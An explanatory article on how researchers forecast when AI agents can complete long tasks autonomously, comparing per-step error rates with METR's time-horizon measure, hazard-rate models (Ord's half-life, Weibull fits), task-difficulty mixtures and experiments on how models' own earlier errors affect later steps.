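# Forecasting when AI agents can work autonomously: step-by-step reliability and task time horizons

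## What are step-level reliability and time horizons, and how would each be used to forecast?

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, until it finishes a task or stops. To finish a long task, an agent must avoid errors or repair them, because later actions build on earlier ones and one early mistake can spoil hours of otherwise sound work. Employers who hope to delegate work and researchers who assess what harm an unsupervised system could do both want to know how long a task current and future agents can complete without supervision.

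Step-level reliability and time horizons are two measurements used to forecast when AI agents can work autonomously. Step-level reliability is how often an agent gets a single action right, including whether that rate changes as the task goes on. The approach comes from reliability engineering, where failure rates are the standard tool for predicting how long a machine will run. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) adapts that field's vocabulary to agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of a whole task, in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

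### One task, measured three ways

In munge_data, one of the tasks Kwa and colleagues used, the goal is to write a Python script that converts data from one layout to another. The conversion rules aren't given, so whoever does the task has to infer them from example files that hold the same data in both layouts. An agent might list the files, open a few, write a first version of the script, run it, compare the output with the examples and fix any mismatches. Each of these actions is a step, meaning one action or operation whose result later actions depend on.

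A task's depth is the number of dependent steps it needs. Its length is the time it takes a skilled human, which is 56 minutes for munge_data. The agent's running time is a third measure, and none of the three determines the others. Khanal and colleagues found that document-processing tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents write code in one go where a person would work by trial and error, and they look fewer things up.

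According to METR, an agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent can work alone, though readers often take it to mean the latter. One of the metric's original authors, in a METR (2026) note on its limitations, describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. An agent with a five-hour horizon might need only forty minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours. It might also run all night on a harder task and produce nothing useful.

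METR counts only serial work towards a task's length, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only in the light of what came before. This brings length close to depth. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the original study, says that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the single steps. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the study, offered the number of actions a task requires as one intuition for what the metric captures, but added that counting actions is "very problematic and mushy" in practice. Human time is therefore partly a proxy for depth, and the gap between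 document work and software work shows how loose a proxy it can be.

Step counts are hard to compare across studies because researchers divide tasks into pieces of very different sizes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), a step is looking up one number in a list and adding it to a running total. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a step is a complete engineering request, such as moving an interpreter for the programming language Lua from version 5.3 to 5.4. Agents spent a median of 45 minutes on each request after the first. A 99% success rate per step, which would be unremarkable for the additions, would be astonishing for the engineering requests.

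### From single steps to whole tasks

Let *p* be the per-step success rate, the probability that the agent does a given step correctly. If each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, the probability of getting *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ. If the agent also never repairs a mistake, so that one wrong step ruins the task, then *p*ⁿ is the probability of finishing the task. An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong has a *p* of 0.99, so its probability of finishing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

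The same relation gives the depth an agent can reach at a chosen level of success *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ = *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln *p* = ln *s*, and hence

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

Sinha and colleagues derive this formula for what they call the horizon length, measured in steps. The table shows its results for three error rates, with depths rounded to the nearest step.

| Errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Depth at 50% success | Depth at 80% success | Depth at 99% success |
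|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets an agent complete about ten times as many steps at the same overall success rate. Sinha and colleagues argue that this matters economically, because a gain in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of short questions but turns an agent that fails after dozens of steps into one that lasts for hundreds. Requiring a 99% chance of finishing the task, instead of 50%, divides the number of steps the agent can complete by about 69, whatever the error rate.

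The formula *p*ⁿ relies on assumptions that real agents violate. It assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far, stays the same throughout the task. If the hazard rate fell as the task went on, long tasks would be easier than *p*ⁿ predicts. The formula also leaves out error recovery, in which an agent notices a mistake and repairs it before it spoils the task. The comparison with the example files in munge_data exists for this purpose. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a step as an error if it changes the state of the task, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that moment, and leads away from a solution. Under this definition, a run can contain an error and still succeed if a later step offsets it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline,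 because recovery and dependence between steps can move the actual success rate well above or below it.

In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps it attempted and solved 18.5% of the tasks, well above what the formula predicts. The tasks run from 5 to 15 steps with a median of 8, and 0.568⁸ is about 1%. Even if every task had only five steps, the formula would predict 6%. The model's successes came in clusters, as did those of the other models. Across all nine, models passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Part of the clustering presumably reflects easy and hard tasks, and part of it broken code that later steps build on. Separating the two would require starting each step from a correct solution to the earlier ones, an experiment Zeng and colleagues leave to future work.

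A single average for *p* therefore loses too much information. A step-level reliability curve keeps more of it by plotting the per-step success rate against the step's position in the task. The curve depends on how researchers score a step that follows an error. Sinha and colleagues mark an addition as correct if the agent added properly, even when the running total was already wrong. Most tests in *Multi-step SWE* recheck earlier behaviour along with the new, so an old defect can make a new step fail. Curves made under these different rules are not comparable, even for the same model.

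### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they complete tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Researchers estimate the length of tasks that lack a reliable human time, as they did for 21 of the roughly 170 tasks in the original study. METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them eight hours or longer.

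The agent then attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in the procedure METR describes on its results page. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. With these results METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones, against the logarithm of human time. For a task of length *t* the curve can be written as

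probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon five times shorter, at 24 minutes, then β is about 0.86 and the curve gives the agent a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Extended to 99% success, the same curve would give a horizon of 35 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. In its note on limitations, it estimates that measuring one would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, because even a perfect agent would look unreliable on a suite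 with 2% broken tasks.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so changing the fit at one end also changes it at the other. In a March analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours. METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours, because without failures on short tasks the curve could fall more steeply on longer ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled. Estimates for single models are also imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

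A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that an agent has an even chance at each task, or that it always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the rest. METR's data fall between these extremes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Much of what looks like chance in the curve therefore comes from differences between tasks. The formula *p*ⁿ with one fixed *p* cannot represent these differences, because it gives every task of equal depth the same odds.

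### Two recipes for a forecast

Forecasting autonomy requires an autonomy threshold, which is a task length and success probability at which an agent could do a specified kind of work unattended. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of human work, or 167 working hours, at 50% success, partly because new employees become useful to their employers after about that long. Other work needs a stricter threshold. METR's note on limitations mentions tasks worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%, and warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate every shorter task.

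The simpler method extrapolates the time horizon over calendar time. It fits a doubling time to the horizons of successive leading models, then counts the doublings needed to reach the threshold. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, and reaching the threshold of 167 hours requires an increase by a factor of about 91, or six and a half doublings. At that rate, this would take 3.7 years, until December 2028. Their own central estimate was later, in mid-2029, because they extrapolated from the long-run trend line and o3 was above it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes using the same method that January. The leading horizon was about five hours, and a little under two doublings a year would bring it to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. The pace has since picked up. Kinniment,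 Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months from that update.

The other method starts from the per-step error rate. Researchers measure it in current agents, project how fast it will decline in later ones, and calculate the success rate on tasks with as many steps as the threshold involves. The power formula can also be used to find the error rate needed for a given success rate. To finish 100 steps with 99% success, an agent that never repairs its errors may make only about one in 10,000 steps. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) applies part of this method. It fits a per-step retention probability to each model's accuracy at increasing depths and uses it to find the depth at which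 accuracy will cross any chosen level. The leading models had retention probabilities between 0.92 and 0.99 on two of the benchmark's three kinds of problem, which by the formula puts the 50% point between 8 and 69 steps.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) projects further. It derives success rates of 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100 steps from a mean per-step reliability of 0.61. But 0.61⁸ is 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is nearly zero, so the arithmetic can easily mislead. Figures like Mittal's could arise from raising each model's rate on each task to the power first, then averaging the results. If an agent had a per-step rate of 1.00 on half its tasks and 0.22 on the other half, the mean would be 0.61 and success at 8 steps would be 50%. Mittal's projection also varies only the number of steps, with a fixed set of models. A forecast in calendar time also needs error rates from several generations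 of models.

The two forecasting methods agree exactly if steps are independent, errors can't be repaired, and every hour of human work corresponds to the same number of steps. Halving the per-step error rate then doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at a given success rate, which doubles its time horizon. If per-step reliability rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% at equal intervals, the time horizon doubles at each interval. Sinha and colleagues use this to show that the length of tasks agents can complete can grow exponentially even as gains on single steps shrink.

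Outside that case, the methods have different weaknesses. Extrapolating the time horizon requires no theory of why agents fail, and whole-task success already accounts for any mistakes the agent recovers from. But it requires ever longer tasks with reliable estimates of how long humans take, and it works only if the past trend continues. Steps are plentiful and often easy to score, and per-step rates could in principle be used to estimate success levels that no suite of long tasks can test directly. However, compounding magnifies errors in the measured rate. Ten mistakes in 1,000 independent steps suggest a success rate of 99% per step, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. If the true rate is 99.3%, success over 100 steps is 50% instead of 37%, and success over 500 steps is more than four times what the measured rate implies.

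Whether step-level measurement forecasts autonomy better than the time-horizon trend therefore depends on how per-step success changes as an agent gets further into a task, how much agents repair their own errors, and whether a curve measured on short stretches of work still holds on long ones. The formula can't provide evidence on any of these.

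## Does the risk of failure stay constant as tasks get longer?

The argument that errors compound became famous as an objection to language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called them doomed at a New York University seminar, the news site PPC Land reported. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Let *e* be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of answers that could still turn out correct. If tokens fail independently and the text can't return to that set, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is *p*ⁿ with tokens as the steps.

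LeCun's slides give the formula with the condition "assuming independence of errors". A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"), reproduces posts in which he accepts that training can make *e* smaller but maintains that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He proposed building fluent models that are not autoregressive.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra but questions the assumptions it shares with *p*ⁿ, including that no error can be undone. If an agent goes off track with probability *a* at each step and, once off track, recovers with probability *r* at each step, its chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*a* + *r*) instead of shrinking to zero. With *a* at 1% and no recovery, 37% of runs are still on track after 100 steps. A 1% chance of recovery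 per step raises that to 57%, and a 20% chance raises it to 95%, where it stays however long the task goes on.

LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman replied that a model's training might pull it back towards the truth after an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) discusses the interview.

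Tokens are also an awkward unit for the argument. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a task and completes the task half the time, the formula gives an *e* of about seven in a million, which is hard to check. An average over tokens also hides that only a few determine whether a program works, while most could hardly ruin it.

### Ord's half-life model

In May 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's results, with human working time as the unit. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The probability *S*(*t*) of completing a task of length *t* then falls exponentially:

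*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

Here *T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, which becomes the agent's half-life. Like a radioactive atom's risk of decaying, the agent's risk of failing in the next minute doesn't depend on how much time has passed.

Many readers of METR's results wonder why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. In the model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. According to Ord, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

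Ord's derivation doesn't require tasks to divide into equal steps. Suppose that the chance of success depends only on total human time, so that one 60-minute task is exactly as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row. Then for any two lengths,

*S*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) = *S*(*t*₁) × *S*(*t*₂),

and an exponential is the only steadily falling curve with this property. The multiplication does assume that failing any part of a task means failing the whole. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks of this kind, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

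Ord compared exponential curves with METR's logistic curves by eye, using METR's success rates for six agents. The exponential curves fitted some agents better and others worse, and overall they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, despite having one adjustable parameter instead of two. Ord called for a formal comparison.

Another check is the ratio of an agent's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon, which under a constant hazard rate is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, for every agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. With a constant hazard rate, its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the noise.

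The same calculation works for any success rate. The table also shows how much later the stricter horizon reaches a given length than the 50% horizon does, for METR's original doubling time of about seven months and the recent one of about 3.6 months.

| Success required | Share of the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
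| 80% | 1/3 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 66 months | 34 months |

Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. If the model held, a forecaster could therefore use the 50% trend alone to predict when agents will reach 99% reliability.

The web version of Ord's paper (2025) also makes an argument about how agents improve. Whatever the shape of an agent's success curve, its horizons at all success rates double together only if the whole curve stretches to twice the length. Ord equates this stretching with halving the hazard rate at every task length, but the two are exactly equivalent only when the hazard rate is constant. In the results Ord used, 50% horizons doubled every 212 days and 80% horizons every 213 days. This suggests that newer agents fail less often at all task lengths,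 while their success curves keep the same shape.

Human results fitted the model less well. People succeeded on about half of METR's tasks that took around an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. Alternatively, he suggested, the gap could arise because METR's human curve averages over people of different ability, and an average of several exponentials falls more slowly than any single exponential. He added in a footnote that averaging over tasks of different difficulty could have the same effect on an agent's curve.

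### A hazard rate that falls with length

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool of survival analysis that includes the exponential as a special case. The probability of success is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*).

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape *k* determines how the hazard rate changes with length. The hazard rate is proportional to *t*^(*k* − 1), so it is constant when *k* is 1, falls when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. When *k* is 0.6, a tenfold increase in task length reduces the hazard rate to 40% of its original value.

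Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model and about 0.37 for humans. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9, while Ord says the models cluster around 0.6. Newer models had a better λ but about the same *k*, which agrees with Ord's earlier point that all horizons double together.

The next table shows how much *k* matters. All three rows describe an agent or person with the same 50% horizon.

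| Shape *k* | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 0.1% | 0.32 | 1/69 |
| 0.6 (typical model, in Ord's reading) | 84% | 6% | 0.15 | 1/1,160 |
| 0.37 (humans) | 74% | 20% | 0.05 | 1/93,000 |

A lower *k* raises the success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon but lowers it on shorter ones, so whether it is better depends on the length of the task.

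In February 2026 Ord abandoned the half-life hypothesis, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. Better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He remained puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A human-like *k* would explain that combination perfectly, yet Hamilton estimated that the model had a human-like λ and the same *k* as other agents. Ord attributed this to the small amount of data on any one model.

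The gap between the human *k* of 0.37 and the agents' 0.6 is weak evidence that humans are better than agents at repairing their mistakes. If *k* is 0.37 and the 50% horizon is an hour and a half, the 99% horizon is 0.06 seconds, yet people plainly do many longer tasks with 99% reliability. At least for short tasks, the human curve must reflect something other than the way people fail as they work. One possible reason is that the people METR hired often failed for reasons that weren't relevant to the task, according to its note on limitations. Failures that affect short and long tasks alike flatten the curve, which lowers *k*.

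### The curves diverge at high reliability

METR's logistic curve, if read as a survival curve, also implies a falling hazard rate, which is inversely proportional to task length on very long tasks. Ord reports that Hamilton found the logistic and Weibull curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but his main conclusion is that nobody knows the 99% horizon even roughly.

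For example, METR originally published horizons for GPT-5 of 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.18, whereas a constant hazard rate predicts 0.32. A Weibull curve through these two points has a *k* of 0.67, and the type of curve METR uses has a slope β of 0.81. The table compares both curves with a half-life model that has the same 50% horizon.

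| Curve for GPT-5 | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2 minutes | 44 minutes | 137 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.67 | 14 seconds | 25 minutes | 137 minutes | 20% |
| Logistic, β = 0.81 | 29 seconds | 25 minutes | 137 minutes | 26% |

The Weibull and logistic horizons at 99% differ here by a factor of two, rather than twenty, because both curves must pass through the same 80% point. Hamilton fitted each curve freely to all the tasks, so the curves could also differ at 80%, and small differences in the middle of the data grow quickly towards the ends.

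Because METR calculates both horizons from one fitted curve, the value of 0.67 for *k* partly depends on its fitting procedure. When Zhao refitted METR's public data with different weights and exclusions, GPT-5's slope was 1.11. This puts the 80% horizon at 0.29 of the 50% horizon and *k* at 0.91, which is close to a constant hazard rate. Later, in March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted numbers from becoming extreme. The mistake had affected its published horizons.

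Whether the risk of failure stays constant matters little to a forecaster who needs only a 50% horizon. At 99% reliability, however, estimates of the horizon range from seconds to minutes even for a single, thoroughly tested model, and any forecast that extends the trend inherits that uncertainty.

### Easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve

The hazard rate in METR's data can fall with task length because the long tasks differ from the short ones, even if agents never become less likely to fail as they work through a task. The data contain only one result for each attempt, success or failure, so they can't show whether an agent's risk of failure drops after the early stages, perhaps because it has understood the problem or fixed its first mistakes.

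Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 0.1% chance of error at each step, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. Both rates stay constant, and any error makes the agent fail the task. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent completes, next to the share predicted from the average error rate of 2.55%. The last column gives the error rate at the next step among runs that haven't yet failed.

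| Steps | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Predicted from the average error rate | Error rate at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.55% |
| 10 | 99% | 60% | 79% | 77% | 1.95% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.6% | 46% | 8% | 0.13% |
| 500 | 61% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0.10% |

By the hundredth step, the observed error rate has fallen to about a twentieth of its original value, even though the agent has not improved. The rate falls because runs on hard tasks have mostly failed by then, so almost all of the surviving runs are on easy ones. A Weibull curve through the success rates at 10 and 100 steps has a *k* of 0.53, lower than the value Ord gives for real agents.

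Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s. People differ in frailty, the frailest die first, and the death rate of a whole population can level off while every individual's risk keeps rising. Zhao shows that any logistic time-horizon curve with a slope β of 1 or less could likewise come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. A curve meets this condition if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, and the published figures for GPT-5 put it well below that threshold. When Zhao simulated such a mixture and fitted a Weibull curve to the results, *k* came out at 0.53, although the true value for every task was 1.

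Zhao also proves more generally that if tasks differ in difficulty but all follow Weibull curves of the same shape, the *k* fitted across tasks is a lower bound on the *k* within each task. A fitted value of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard rate that falls during each task (*k* = 0.6), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises steeply (*k* = 2). Measuring the fitted curve more precisely wouldn't distinguish these cases, because all three produce the same curve.

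METR's tasks do differ in this way. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If it had an even chance at each task, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only one task in 64. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that, across 26 models and 228 tasks, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The expected figure would have been about 60% if the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimates that tasks of equal length differ so much in difficulty that the 80% horizon for a task of average difficulty is about ten times the 80% horizon for a task drawn at random.

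Some of this variation is specific to individual models, since one model may have learned a software library that another hasn't. The source of the variation doesn't affect the shape of a single model's curve. That shape depends on whether the model's odds of success vary among tasks of the same length, and repeated attempts show that they do.

Human time is an uneven guide to difficulty in another way. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, then climbs again. A constant risk per human minute would make a thirty-minute task much harder than a two-minute one. The smooth Weibull and logistic curves can't reproduce the plateau either, so part of any fitted *k* may come from fitting a simple curve to an uneven relationship.

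How best to delegate work depends on whether the hazard rate falls because agents repair their mistakes or because some tasks are easier than others. In the example with easy and hard tasks, an agent reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to nine steps. An employer who could recognise the easy tasks in advance could delegate those of up to 223 steps at the same success rate. Sorting tasks would gain nothing if they were all alike and the hazard rate fell because agents repaired their mistakes. The explanation also affects the value of a second attempt. Running GPT-5 again is worthwhile on the tasks where its results vary, but nearly pointless on the third of tasks that it never solved.

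Forecasts based on the time-horizon trend are less exposed to this problem, as long as future tasks resemble METR's. In the example, the agent completes 30% of 500-step tasks, whatever the cause of the falling error rate. Forecasts based on per-step error rates are much more exposed. Someone who measured an average error rate of 2.55% on short tasks and assumed it stayed constant would predict 8% success at 100 steps, when the true figure is 46%. Someone who treated the falling error rate as a property of the agent and applied it to only hard tasks would be too optimistic. They would expect nearly half of the tasks to succeed at 100 steps, when fewer than 1% would.

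### What repeated attempts reveal

Repeated attempts at the same task offer a way to separate the two explanations, because difficulty stays fixed while chance varies. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task of difficulty *z* and length *t* with probability

exp(−*z*(*t*/λ)^*k*).

The probability that four separate attempts all succeed is this number to the fourth power, exp(−4*z*(*t*/λ)^*k*). A single attempt at an equally difficult task 4^(1/*k*) times as long has the same probability of success. Requiring all four attempts to succeed should therefore divide the 50% horizon by 4^(1/*k*), whatever the mixture of easy and hard tasks.

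If the hazard rate were constant within each task, the horizon would shrink by a factor of four. If every task of a given length were equally hard and the hazard rate fell with a *k* of 0.6, it would shrink by a factor of ten. Zhao reports that Alfredo Merlet Echavarría measured the factor on METR's data, averaged over models, and found 2.3 to 2.4, which corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6 in this model. Agents repeat their successes far more consistently than they would if the hazard rate fell within tasks, which suggests that it rises.

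Zhao's own analysis of METR's data, which compares attempts in pairs, points in the same direction. No model's *k* was clearly below 1 in any of the main analyses. For the five leading models in METR's original data release, all with horizons of at least 100 minutes, *k* was clearly above 1. Zhao also cites an anonymous paper, still under review, whose title calls the declining hazard rate a "pooling artefact". That paper uses a different method to correct for differences between tasks and also finds values of *k* above 1.

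The result is less secure than this agreement suggests. Attempts that METR launches together may share a server fault or some other accident, which makes their outcomes agree for reasons unrelated to the task and raises the estimate of *k*. Zhao therefore compared only attempts from different batches. All five leading models in the original release still had values clearly above 1, but in the newer and larger release, only three of the five leading models that allowed the comparison did. When Zhao left out tasks whose human completion times METR had estimated rather than measured, none of the ten leading models in the newer release had a *k* clearly above 1. The median estimate over all 20 models was still about 1.3, so the evidence was weaker but still pointed to a *k* above 1.

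An estimate of *k* from whole tasks describes what happens within a task only if the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It could easily be false, because an eight-hour software task may start with a larger codebase, a longer specification and more ways to choose a bad design. Success would then drop steeply with length even if the hazard rate stayed flat throughout each task, and the estimate of *k* would be too high. In a controlled test with chains of arithmetic, Zhao found that two open models made more mistakes on the same opening steps when the chain was longer.

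If longer tasks are harder from the start, whole-task results usually look the same as those from a hazard rate that rises during a run. Zhao proves that no statistical method can distinguish the two from final outcomes alone, as long as each task's chance of success falls as the task gets longer. METR's data are therefore enough to show that a falling curve doesn't imply that agents recover, but not to establish what explains the curve instead. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to record whether runs are still correct partway through, using tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps. Mittal scored individual steps and reports a hazard rate that accelerates within a run.

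## What happens when each step is scored separately?

A final pass or fail doesn't show when a run went wrong, so some researchers also score individual steps. Sinha and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled experiment of this kind. An agent can fail a long task by choosing the wrong steps (a planning failure) or by making a mistake while carrying out the right ones (an execution failure). Their task supplies the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so only execution can fail.

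### A task with nothing to plan

The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. It then receives one word per turn, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the correct totals after those two words are 88 and 57. All steps are about equally difficult, and runs stay in the data after an error, so a fall in accuracy can't come from a changing mix of easy and hard tasks.

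Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each did this task 100 times. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first word. Within 15 turns, however, fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to cause that many failures.

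Accuracy on individual turns declined as the runs went on, whereas people usually get better at a repetitive task with practice. Some models performed perfectly for 100 turns but began making errors when Sinha and colleagues extended the runs.

Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones from the same family. Their advantage couldn't have come from knowing more facts or planning better, since the task requires neither. Testing only the first step would have shown almost no difference between most of the models.

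In further tests, models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy fell slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The errors therefore come mostly from having to keep track of the total while doing something else.

### What earlier errors do to later steps

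Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They varied the share of these answers that were wrong and always measured accuracy at turn 100, so the length of the conversation stayed the same.

Both explanations were right. Even after an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

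Larger models stayed accurate over longer tasks, but size did not protect them from the effect of earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but did worse when errors had been inserted into that history. The proposed explanation is that training teaches language models to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a series of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in a text, including patterns of mistakes.

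Self-conditioning makes further errors more likely after the first, which explains why errors cluster, but it can't cause the first error. The hazard rate applies only to runs with no failures so far, and these contain no mistakes for the model to imitate. If a single error ruins the task, only the effect of length can raise the hazard rate. Self-conditioning matters for tasks that tolerate some errors or allow repairs.

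The distinction can change a forecast greatly. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong until its first error and 10% wrong afterwards. Averaged over all runs, its error rate climbs from 1% at the first step to nearly 7% at the hundredth. Multiplying the average success rates of all 100 steps gives a 1% chance of a flawless run, but the true chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To estimate the hazard rate, researchers need a step-level reliability curve that includes, at each step, only the runs with no errors so far.

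### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, behaved differently. Sinha and colleagues repeated the planted-error test on Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, and accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever text came before. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model handles each new turn more independently. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer to their previous answers. Ordinary Gemma3 models still did worse after planted errors, even when prompted to think step by step.

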